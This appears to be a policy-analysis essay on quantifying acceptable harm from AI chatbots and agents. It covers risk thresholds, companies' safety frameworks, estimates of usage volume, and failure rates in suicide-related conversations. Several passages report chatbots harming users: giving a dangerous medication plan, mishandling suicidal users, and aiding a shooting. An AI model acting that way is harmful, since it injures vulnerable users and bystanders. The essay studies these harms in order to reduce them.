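|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
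| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

In the right-hand column, frequency times deaths is always one death in 10,000 years. Under the Dutch rule, this product falls tenfold with each row, so the regulator accepts fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. A supporter of the Dutch rule could argue that a large accident does extra damage by overwhelming hospitals and destroying public trust. An opponent could answer that 1,000 people who die separately matter as much as 1,000 who die together, and that the money spent meeting the stricter limits on rare disasters could save more lives elsewhere.

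The limits vary even more than the slopes. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million per year for moving dangerous goods in Britain to one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The activities differ, but a factor of 100,000 suggests that the institutions also made different choices.

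A frequency–severity curve suits the hypothetical case of a chatbot that helps someone release a virus, but it doesn't cover most of the harm in the lawsuits against chatbot companies, where people die one at a time. If 1,200 users died after 1,200 separate conversations, none of those deaths would fall on a curve that starts at 10 deaths per event. An operator of a mass-market chatbot therefore also needs a limit on total deaths per year.

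The curve is also hard to use at the other extreme. Extending the Dutch line to an accident that kills a million people gives a limit of one in a million billion per year, which no test could confirm. For harm on that scale, an operator might instead limit the probability of a catastrophe over several decades.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, however likely anyone is to try. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, which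 places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to harm.

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of a planned release, comparing it with the limit, and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below it. Most other industries work this way. A company can also use the threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. Suppose it accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance that its model helps cause a mass poisoning. It would work out the steps from a chatbot's answer to a release of poison, estimate how capable a model would have to be to push the chance above one in 10,000, and require stronger safeguards for models at least that capable. Staff could then test each model's chemistry skills without re-estimating the risk of terrorism for every release.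 The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to help decide which general requirements to impose on reactors.

Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use for now, with direct use as a supplement. In both cases they want the threshold to inform the decision but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still poor. They also argue that companies should set the threshold before they estimate the risk. A company that has spent a year building a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

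A review of other industries found several ways to set the tolerable level of harm. The UK's Health and Safety Executive looked at risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of deaths to economic benefit, measured by airline revenue, and applied it to shipping. For AI, revenue would be a poor measure of benefit because it leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries and much of the value that a chatbot's free users get.

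Where AI adds to a danger that already exists, such as cybercrime, some prefer to limit the increase. The limit should be an absolute number rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is difficult. If each company compares its model only with a world that already contains its competitors' models, each can call its own contribution small while the total keeps growing.

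Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a wider range of harms that need limits. They include discrimination, manipulation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, because they expect much of the damage to build up gradually across many uses. This wider range would cover the scattered deaths that a frequency–severity curve misses. They doubt that risk estimates for rare catastrophes can give a clear line, since these estimates often span a very wide range, and they favour "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For instance, if a risk estimate were uncertain by a factor of ten, a developer could set its working limit at a tenth of the risk it is willing to accept. They give recommendations for different types of risk but chose not to draw explicit red lines.

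### What companies and laws count as severe harm

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless they took adequate precautions. Twelve developers have since published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and all scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could have stricter internal limits. The researchers work at the nonprofit SaferAI and disclose that it helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework.

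Several frameworks specify how bad an outcome has to be, and laws have begun to do so too. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of people hurt in one incident. The EU's AI Act describes systemic risk in general terms, such as harm to public health or society as a whole, but its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death. The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, leaves each company to define the level of risk it will accept.

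| Where the definition appears | Harm that counts | Numerical limit on probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | None |
| Meta's framework | Listed outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None |
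| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", without a definition | None |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack | None |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Among other harms, one death or serious harm to one person's health | None |

None of these definitions gives an operator a value for T. "Thousands of deaths" specifies only severity, and a company that accepts that harm once in 100 years is taking a thousand times more risk than one that accepts it once in 100,000 years. The company definitions also leave out nearly all the harm that has led to lawsuits. The death of Bowen Wan, who followed what her parents say was ChatGPT's plan for coming off her epilepsy medication, would count as serious under the EU definition but falls far below the thresholds of OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's framework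 also covers only risks that meet several tests, one of which is that the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. An operator has to find another basis for its limits on everyday injuries.

### Failure budgets for different uses

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a "failure budget" for each type of use. The budget is the highest acceptable number of failures per 1,000 requests, after weighting them by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

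| Type of use | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbots | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries, internal search | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes | 100 |

The classes are easy to apply, and Bajaj sensibly wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to choose the class together before anyone picks a model. But the budgets don't account for the volume of use. As a customer-facing product, the reference chatbot would be allowed 20 million weighted failures a day, which could include more than 6 million critical ones. The budgets are lenient even at a small scale. The strictest one would allow a hospital triage assistant that handled 3,000 patients a day to make one critical error every day.

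The weights cause a further problem, because a critical failure uses only six times as much of the budget as a trivial one. An operator could offset a dangerous answer by fixing six spelling mistakes. The paper's example also contains an error, reporting that a credit assistant with 100,000 requests and 5 weighted failures has used 50% of its budget when the formula gives 5%.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, calculate the value of a deployed system as the benefit of its correct answers minus its costs, including the expected cost of any failure that can reasonably be priced. They leave severe failures, such as a dangerous clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, out of this calculation and set a hard limit on their probability instead. They reject any system that exceeds the limit, however useful it is. They treat severe failures separately partly because adding a severity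 score to a dollar amount gives a meaningless number.

Some failures, such as those of the airline's chatbot, can reasonably be weighed against the benefits. If one message in 10,000 costs a customer $300, the average loss is 3 cents a message, which the airline can repay and compare with what it saves on staff. But the same calculation could also justify many deaths. Suppose each of the reference chatbot's messages were worth 10 cents to its user. A year's 1.46 trillion messages would be worth $146 billion, which at $10 million per life would outweigh up to 14,600 deaths a year.

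A hard limit does not completely remove the trade-off, because somebody has to choose the limit. If an operator could cut deaths from 10 a year to one by spending $1 billion a year and decides against it, it has implicitly judged that saving those nine lives is not worth the money. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators should consider benefits when they define a threshold, even if companies may not use those benefits later to justify exceeding it. Abbas and colleagues state their limits in words, such as an "extremely low" probability of severe clinical errors for an offline clinical assistant, and do not say whether that means one in a million or one in a billion.

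### Are the numbers too precise?

Many people object to numerical limits because nobody can estimate AI risk accurately enough to tell whether it is below a limit. There are few past incidents, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and the worst outcomes have never happened. A limit also encourages companies to underestimate risk, because a company that has to show a risk below one in 10,000 can adjust its assumptions until its estimate is low enough. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different experts to assess each step towards the harm, so that no one assessor controls the result.

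Aviation regulators have also declined to calculate some probabilities. The JAA excluded software from its calculations because engineers could not tell how many errors remained after testing. It instead required manufacturers to follow approved methods for developing and checking software. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to calculate a probability, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Critics of numerical limits for AI can fairly argue that a large language model is more like aviation software than a mechanical part such as a valve.

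A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it names one. An explicit limit lets outsiders challenge that choice and see whether the company later weakens it. The limit can be useful without being exact. The FAA treats results up to three times its one-in-a-billion figure as close enough, and the figure has worked even though it rests on an arbitrary assumption of 100 failure conditions. But regulators know from decades of flights that aircraft built to that figure are acceptably safe. Chatbot operators could get similar feedback on everyday injuries, since even one serious injury per billion messages would mean 1,460 cases a year for the reference chatbot. They cannot get it for a catastrophe that has never occurred, so a numerical limit on catastrophes deserves much less trust.

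### Benefits and the human alternative

A limit on the deaths a chatbot causes does not account for the deaths the chatbot prevents. Some users will recognise a stroke because the chatbot described the symptoms, and a limit so strict that the chatbot refused medical questions could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The alternative to the chatbot also matters, because pharmacists and doctors make mistakes too, and some people have neither to ask.

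These benefits are a good reason to allow a higher T, but the operator needs evidence of them, and the lives saved are harder to count than the lives lost. The benefits also don't excuse deaths that the operator could easily prevent. A chatbot that saves 5,000 people a year and kills 1,200 is better than no chatbot, but if a filter would prevent 1,000 of those deaths with little difficulty, leaving it out is hard to defend. The same conclusion follows from the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

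Comparing an AI's error rate with a professional's can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose a tenth as often as a pharmacist does, but answers a hundred times as many questions. It is safer per answer but causes ten times as many injuries. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the additional users would have done without the chatbot. If they would have guessed at a dose, it may have helped them, but if they would have taken nothing and recovered, it has added injuries.

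### People who never chose the risk

Users can stop using a chatbot, and they get something in return for the risk. A bystander shot by a gunman who planned the attack with a chatbot can't opt out of the risk and gets nothing in return. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over such a shooting. The HSE makes a similar distinction, tolerating ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. By that logic, the limit should be stricter for non-users than for users.

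The total number of deaths would still depend on how many people are exposed. If non-users faced a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the "broadly acceptable" level, the reference chatbot would cause about 700 deaths a year among the roughly 7 billion people who do not use it. Separate limits on total deaths among users and non-users would make the non-user deaths visible, whereas under a single limit an operator could make the chatbot safer for users while exposing non-users to more danger.

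Consent is also a weak justification for some users. Adam Raine was 16 and Mathias Habib was 15 when they died, and a delusional person may be unable to judge a chatbot's advice. American rules for liquefied gas sites set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An operator could likewise set stricter limits for teenagers and for conversations that show signs of a mental health crisis.

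### Who decides

No institution has agreed authority to choose T for AI. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should do it, because companies keep the profits while other people bear much of the harm. The NRC consulted the public on its safety goals, but when Stelling and colleagues rated AI companies on whether they seek outside guidance on how much harm to tolerate, almost all scored zero. Raman and colleagues want companies, governments, researchers and civil society to set thresholds together, but do not say whose view should prevail if these groups disagree.

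A national regulator would have its own difficulties, because the reference chatbot has users in many countries and could assist a cyberattack on a hospital anywhere. A country that hosts a successful AI company also has more to gain from a loose limit than a country that only bears the risk. Regulators can disagree widely even about familiar technologies, as the Swiss and British limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths show.

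Until a regulator sets a limit on harm, companies will keep choosing their own, and the law gives them little reason to state those limits clearly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It would be easier to fine a company that published a limit of 10 serious injuries a year than one that promised to prevent "severe" harm without defining it. A regulator that wants numerical limits may therefore have to require them from every company at once.

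## Estimating how many times a system is used

A company that runs a chatbot can count messages in its own logs. Few companies publish a current total, so regulators, researchers and journalists who want to check a chatbot against a limit on harm usually have to estimate N, the number of exposures per year, from public figures. Doubling N halves the permitted failure rate, so the estimate affects that rate as much as the limit does.

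### Official figures, press reports and guesses

OpenAI confirmed in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a software vendor's guide, calls this the latest daily total that OpenAI has disclosed. Newer user counts come from a press briefing on December 2, 2026, where OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

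Some official figures deserve more trust than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, and a company that misleads investors when it goes public risks lawsuits. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, gave the 1.2 billion figure more casually, at a dinner that OpenAI hosted, and Kantrowitz quotes him in an interview titled *OpenAI*.

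Press reports sometimes rely on figures that a company has not announced. In July 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) cited internal company data. OpenAI confirmed the report by announcing the milestone in August, but outsiders could not have checked it when it appeared. Several articles can also come from one statement. Mediasat cites Business Insider on the December figures, and Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) cites Bloomberg, but both describe the same OpenAI briefing, so they count as one piece of evidence.

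The weakest figures are outside estimates and numbers with no clear source. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Surpasses 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts, Challenging Search Engine Norms* reports independent estimates of 13.7 to 16.4 billion Google searches a day. Feedough, a statistics site, gives 3 billion messages a day "across all products" for OpenAI in August 2025. If Superlines is right about the latest official total, OpenAI never published the 3 billion figure.

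| Figure | Value | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 2.5 billion a day | July 2025 | Official |
| ChatGPT users | Over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | Official |
| Gemini app users | Over 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Official |
| Anthropic customers | About 40 million | November 2026 | Official |
| ChatGPT close to 1 billion weekly users | – | July 2026 | Press report of internal data |
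| Google searches | 13.7 to 16.4 billion a day | Mid-2025 | Outside estimate |
| Messages across all OpenAI products | 3 billion a day | August 2025 | Unclear origin |
| ChatGPT messages | 4 billion a day | Late 2026 | Extrapolation, derived below |

### From 2.5 billion messages to 4 billion

The simplest method takes the last published total and scales it by the growth in users:

messages a day now = messages a day then × (users now / users then)

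For ChatGPT, the estimate is 2.5 billion × (1.2 billion / 700 million), or about 4.3 billion messages a day. This assumes that weekly users still send an average of about 3.6 messages a day, as they did in July 2025.

The old message count and the old user count have to come from the same month. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 800 million in October. Dividing July's messages by October's users would give 3.1 messages per user and a current total of 3.75 billion, both too low.

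The reference deployment rounds 4.3 billion messages a day down to 4 billion, or 1.46 trillion a year. OpenAI's user count for mid-2025 was "over" 700 million, and if the true number was 750 million, the method gives exactly 4 billion. Rounding down makes the permitted failure rate slightly too lenient. Under the earlier limit of 10 serious injuries a year, 4.3 billion messages a day would allow one failure in 157 million messages instead of one in 146 million. Any such estimate needs a date because use keeps growing.

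### Whether people still send as many messages

Older figures give some support to the assumption that use per person stays constant. In December 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that ChatGPT users sent 1 billion messages a day, according to Analytics Insight, which misdates the statement to December 2025. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the time, so each sent an average of about 3.3 messages a day. By July 2025 the average was 3.6, a rise of only 7%, while the number of users had more than doubled.

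More recent data suggests that use per person is rising. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than when they started.

Raising the estimate by half would give 6.4 billion messages a day, but this is probably too high, because established users already sent many of the messages in the 2025 total. Suppose that established users send 1.5 times as many messages as new users, and that nobody leaves. In July 2025, about 400 million of the 700 million users had been there since February of that year, so the average user sent about 1.29 times as many messages as a new user. In late 2026, about 900 million of the 1.2 billion users had been there since February of that year, which raised the average to about 1.38 times. This 7% increase raises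 the estimate from 4.3 to 4.6 billion messages a day.

The calculation assumes that the extra messages result from experience. They could also come from new features, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0, which came out in April 2026, in the middle of the period that OpenAI studied. In that case, people who joined years ago would be sending more too. The total could then be nearer 6.4 billion, and the limit of 10 injuries would allow only one failure in 234 million messages.

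Use per person can also change quickly. Google (2025) reported that queries to its Gemini app had tripled in one quarter, which is unlikely to have come from new users alone. There is some evidence that ChatGPT's volume fell in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June. Unless Americans sent at least 40% more prompts to the seven assistants in total, ChatGPT's American volume shrank. This is weak evidence about the worldwide total, because Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, and Americans sent only about 13% of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025.

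### Checking the total by other routes

A second estimate starts from images. Fry said that people create 1.5 billion images a week with ChatGPT, or about 214 million a day. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that 7.8% of messages involve multimedia. If each of those messages produced one image, ChatGPT would handle 214 million / 0.078, or about 2.7 billion messages a day.

The multimedia category also includes requests to analyse a photo or find other media, according to OpenAI's guide to its usage data. If two-thirds of multimedia messages ask for a new image, the total becomes 4.1 billion. The total could be lower, though, because one message may return several images and because the 7.8% share is several months older than the image count, while multimedia was the fastest-growing type of use. If the share had reached 10% and every multimedia message produced one image, the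 total would be 2.1 billion. Estimating from image counts therefore supports a total of a few billion a day but can't distinguish 3 billion from 4 billion.

Comparing ChatGPT with Google Search offers another check. Fry put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* contrasts this with the 12% that the search analytics company Ahrefs estimated from mid-2025 data. If Google's volume stayed the same, ChatGPT's search-like queries grew by two-thirds. Scaling all 2.5 billion messages by the same amount gives about 4.2 billion.

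The match with 4.3 billion is partly luck. Google's volume has grown, which would raise the result, while searches have probably become a larger share of ChatGPT use, which would lower it. OpenAI did not identify the Google figure it used, and Ahrefs may have counted differently. This route also starts from the same 2.5 billion messages as the main estimate, so any error in that total would affect both. Only the image route is independent of that total.

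For everyday chat, N is probably between about 3 and 6.5 billion messages a day, which is within a factor of two of the reference figure. An outsider who wants to be cautious should use the top of that range. The harm probability h is far less certain than N.

### What the public counts leave out

ChatGPT's message count covers only part of the use of OpenAI's models. The study that UNU summarised left out business and education accounts, logged-out users and people under 18. OpenAI's regularly updated *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only individual plans, excluding business accounts and the coding agent Codex. It also can't be used to estimate total messages, because it reports each topic's share of 100,000 sampled messages a month, not the number of messages sent.

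The missing business accounts make little difference to the total. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026. If each sent 20 messages a day, they would add 180 million messages a day, less than 5% of the reference figure. Teenagers may also be few, but leaving them out matters more for safety, since several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of minors. Adult message counts don't measure how often a chatbot could fail a teenager.

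#### Programming interfaces

A much larger gap comes from the programming interface, or API, through which other companies build a model into their own products. An airline's chatbot may run on an OpenAI model without its customers being counted as ChatGPT users. Companies report API volume in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026, up from 6 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Alphabet reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's own models in October 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

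Converting tokens into exposures requires a guess at how many tokens a request uses. OpenAI's 15 billion tokens a minute is 21.6 trillion a day, and Google's 32 billion a minute is about 46 trillion a day.

| Tokens per request | OpenAI API requests a day | Google API requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a short question and answer) | 22 billion | 46 billion |
| 5,000 (a few pages) | 4.3 billion | 9.2 billion |
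| 50,000 (a long document or a lot of code) | 430 million | 920 million |

At 5,000 tokens per request, OpenAI's API would handle about as many requests as ChatGPT handles messages. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to actual use, and the choice of row changes the total by a factor of 50. The token figures also can't be used to check usage of either company's chat app. Google described its count as tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", which excludes the Gemini app.

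The number of people who use a system can be a poor guide to how much it is used, as Anthropic's case shows. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Mediasat puts Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, and five customers account for about a quarter of the total.

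Use per customer has not been constant. According to Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900. Spending is not the same as volume, because prices differ between models, but assuming that Anthropic's traffic grows in proportion to its number of customers could give an estimate several times too low.

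#### Search, internal use and models that anyone can run

Google shows AI-written summaries to people who came only to search, and a wrong dose in a summary can injure them just as it can injure a chatbot user. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging its AI Overviews, its conversational AI Mode and ordinary search into one product, which will make the AI answers harder to count separately. If we assume that a quarter of the estimated 13.7 to 16.4 billion daily searches produce an AI answer, there would be 3.4 to 4.1 billion exposures a day, about as many as the reference chatbot has. Google reports more than 50 billion visual searches a month, or about 1.6 billion a day, but this is not a count of AI answers.

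Developers also use their own models, and a count of customers' tokens would leave out this use. Google's Chrome, Ads and Search teams, for example, shipped 35% more code with Gemini 4 Argon. A failure there could still reach the public if, say, a model introduced a security flaw into a browser.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, may have no central log of use. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one company might download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a hobbyist might download it and never run it. The developer therefore can't measure N, and would have to assume a conservatively high number of uses and base the required failure rate on that.

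### Counting an agent's actions

Messages are a poor unit for measuring how much an agent is used, because one request can set off hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending emails, and each action can fail. If each action independently fails 1 time in 10,000, VentureBeat's rule for multi-step tasks gives a 200-action task a 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%, chance of at least one failure.

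| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

To bring the share of failed 200-action tasks down to 1 in 10,000, the agent could fail in only about one action in 2 million. Failures tend to cluster, so this calculation overstates how many tasks go wrong. An agent that misunderstands its instructions might take 20 wrong actions in one task and none in the next 19. That averages one wrong action per task, but only one of the 20 tasks fails. The damage in each failed task could be greater, though.

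OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, have no fixed task length. Mediasat describes them as always on and able to work without a prompt, each with its own cloud computer for browsing. A dot can watch a user's email and calendar and sign in to websites with the user's permission. At 100 actions a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a dot would average 3.65 failures a year, and only about 3% of dots would go a year without one. Users have to confirm every payment, which lowers h for purchases, but some other actions that could do harm may not require confirmation.

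Public figures on agent use are scarce. OpenAI reported more than 2 million weekly Codex users in early 2026 but did not say how many actions Codex takes. If each user ran one 200-action task every working day, Codex would take about 290 million actions a day averaged over the week, or 7% of the reference chatbot's message count. Five such tasks per working day would bring that to 1.4 billion. A similar guess for dots is that a tenth of OpenAI's 100 million paying customers each run one that takes 100 actions a day, for a total of 1 billion.

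Even a small amount of agent work inside a chatbot would increase N. If 1% of the reference chatbot's messages each started a 200-action task, those 40 million tasks would add 8 billion actions a day, twice the number of messages. The reference deployment counts only messages. An operator whose chatbot acts on users' behalf should count its actions separately, with a separate h, because a wrong sentence and a deleted file are not equally likely to hurt someone.

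An operator can count either tasks or actions, provided that N and the failure rate use the same unit. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day, each taking 200 actions, and fails in 1 action in 10,000. It takes 200 million actions a day, so it fails 20,000 times. Multiplying the per-action failure rate by the number of tasks would give only 100 failures.

### Mistakes that distort the estimate

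**Weekly and monthly users.** A monthly count is larger than a weekly count because it includes people who use a product only once or twice a month. OpenAI said in June 2026 that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users and in August that it had a billion weekly users, two milestones a reader could easily confuse. Some reports don't give the period. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) says that the Gemini app "has reached one billion users", and only Alphabet's earnings presentation specifies that they are monthly.

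If Gemini's billion monthly users sent messages at ChatGPT's rate of 3.6 a day per weekly user, Gemini would handle 3.6 billion messages a day. If only 600 million of them used it each week, the same rate would give 2.1 billion. Comscore estimates that Gemini had 30% of American prompts in June 2026 and ChatGPT had 50%. If that ratio held worldwide, Gemini would handle about 2.4 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's 4 billion, which is closer to the lower estimate.

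Usage can be counted in messages or conversations. Kantrowitz asked Fry whether 20 prompts in one conversation count as one search or 20. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI counts each question that triggers a web search separately. The distinction matters just as much when estimating failures. If the average conversation had five messages, the reference chatbot's 4 billion daily messages would be 800 million conversations. One failure per million messages would mean 4,000 failures a day, but multiplying that rate by the number of conversations would give only 800.

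On July 31, 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's models reached more than a billion active users and more than 2 million businesses, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reports. A day earlier, Hess had described ChatGPT alone as still approaching a billion weekly users. The two figures are not interchangeable, because Friar's covers the company's models and Hess's covers a single product.

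The same distinction affects the limit on harm. Suppose a regulator allows a model to cause 10 serious injuries a year, and the model answers as many API requests as ChatGPT messages, with the same chance of harm per failure. The model can then fail at most once in 292 million exposures. If the operator of ChatGPT applied the full limit of 10 to its own traffic, and the companies using the API together did the same for theirs, both would allow one failure in 146 million exposures. The model would then cause 20 serious injuries a year while everyone appeared to meet the target.

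## Separating risky conversations from harmless ones

N includes every message, and most messages could never hurt anyone. A chatbot can therefore have a very low failure rate over all its traffic and still often fail suicidal users. To detect this, an operator needs a second failure rate that covers only the messages in which a failure could do harm.

### Two rates for the same failures

Suppose 50,000 of the airline chatbot's million messages a year ask about fares, and all 500 of its wrong answers are replies to them. The fare questions are the *at-risk traffic*, meaning the exposures in which the failure could occur and matter. Their share of all traffic, s, is 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5%. The *conditional failure rate*, c, is the number of failures divided by the at-risk exposures only, which is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. Multiplying s by c gives the average failure rate, because the at-risk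 exposures cancel:

p = (at-risk exposures / all exposures) × (failures / at-risk exposures) = s × c

For the airline, p is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The formula assumes that every failure falls in the at-risk traffic. If the remaining traffic also fails, at a rate c₀, then p = s × c + (1 − s) × c₀.

Now suppose the airline lets customers track lost luggage through the chatbot, which brings in another million messages a year. None of these messages can produce a wrong fare. The average failure rate falls to 1 in 4,000 because the share s has halved, but c is still 1%. The chatbot still gives 500 wrong answers, and 100 customers still lose money.

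This dilution does no damage to the basic equation, N × p × h, because N doubled when p halved. It misleads people who look at p alone, or who set a target for p and keep it as traffic grows. An airline with a fixed target of 1 in 2,000 could now give 1,000 wrong answers about fares and still meet it. A target for c avoids the problem:

c = T / (N × s × h)

N × s is the number of at-risk exposures, so luggage questions don't affect it. If the airline accepts 10 losses a year and h is 0.2, it can get one fare answer in 1,000 wrong, however many people ask about luggage.

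### How often people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

The best public figures on risky traffic come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the shares of users and messages that showed signs of three kinds of distress. The last two columns of the table apply these shares to the reference deployment.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week | Messages a day |
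|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million | 2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 | 400,000 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The shares are also rounded, so a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, or 200,000 to 600,000 messages a day.

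If the chatbot answers 1% of the 2 million suicide-related messages badly, for instance by discouraging the user from telling anyone, it mishandles 20,000 messages a day from people who may be thinking about suicide. Yet if it answers all other messages safely, its failure rate averaged over all messages is only 0.0005 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. Even if it answered every suicide-related message badly, its operator could truthfully report that 99.95% of its replies were safe.

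The 1% is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published the real rate. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and other safeguards had cut the rate of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in live use by an estimated 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The reference deployment would still have 70,000 failures a day in the first case and 700 in the second.

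### Why shares of users and messages differ

A user counts towards the weekly share after a single worrying conversation, even if the rest of their messages that week are harmless. The message share is the number of worrying messages divided by all messages from all users. In the reference deployment, the average user sends about 23 messages a week. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, so each affected user sends about 3 such messages a week on average. Gizmodo calculated a similar ratio from OpenAI's figures at the time, with 1.8 million such messages a week from 560,000 people.

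The same division gives about 8 suicide-related messages per person, but this figure is less reliable. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs, so some of the messages come from people outside the 0.15%.

A few people also write far more than others. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at 29. Her conversations with the chatbot over several months fill nearly 1,800 pages. Someone like her adds one to a weekly count of users but a great many to a count of messages.

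Confusing the share of users with the share of messages produces large errors. Applying the user share of 0.15% to 4 billion daily messages gives 6 million suicide-related messages a day, three times the correct number. An operator setting a required rate per message should use the message share. The user share is more useful for individual risk, because it measures how many people face the danger.

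### Scores on difficult test conversations

OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category. In automated grading, 91% of its replies about suicide and self-harm matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. The score for psychosis, mania and similar emergencies rose from 27% to 92%, and the score for emotional reliance from 50% to 97%.

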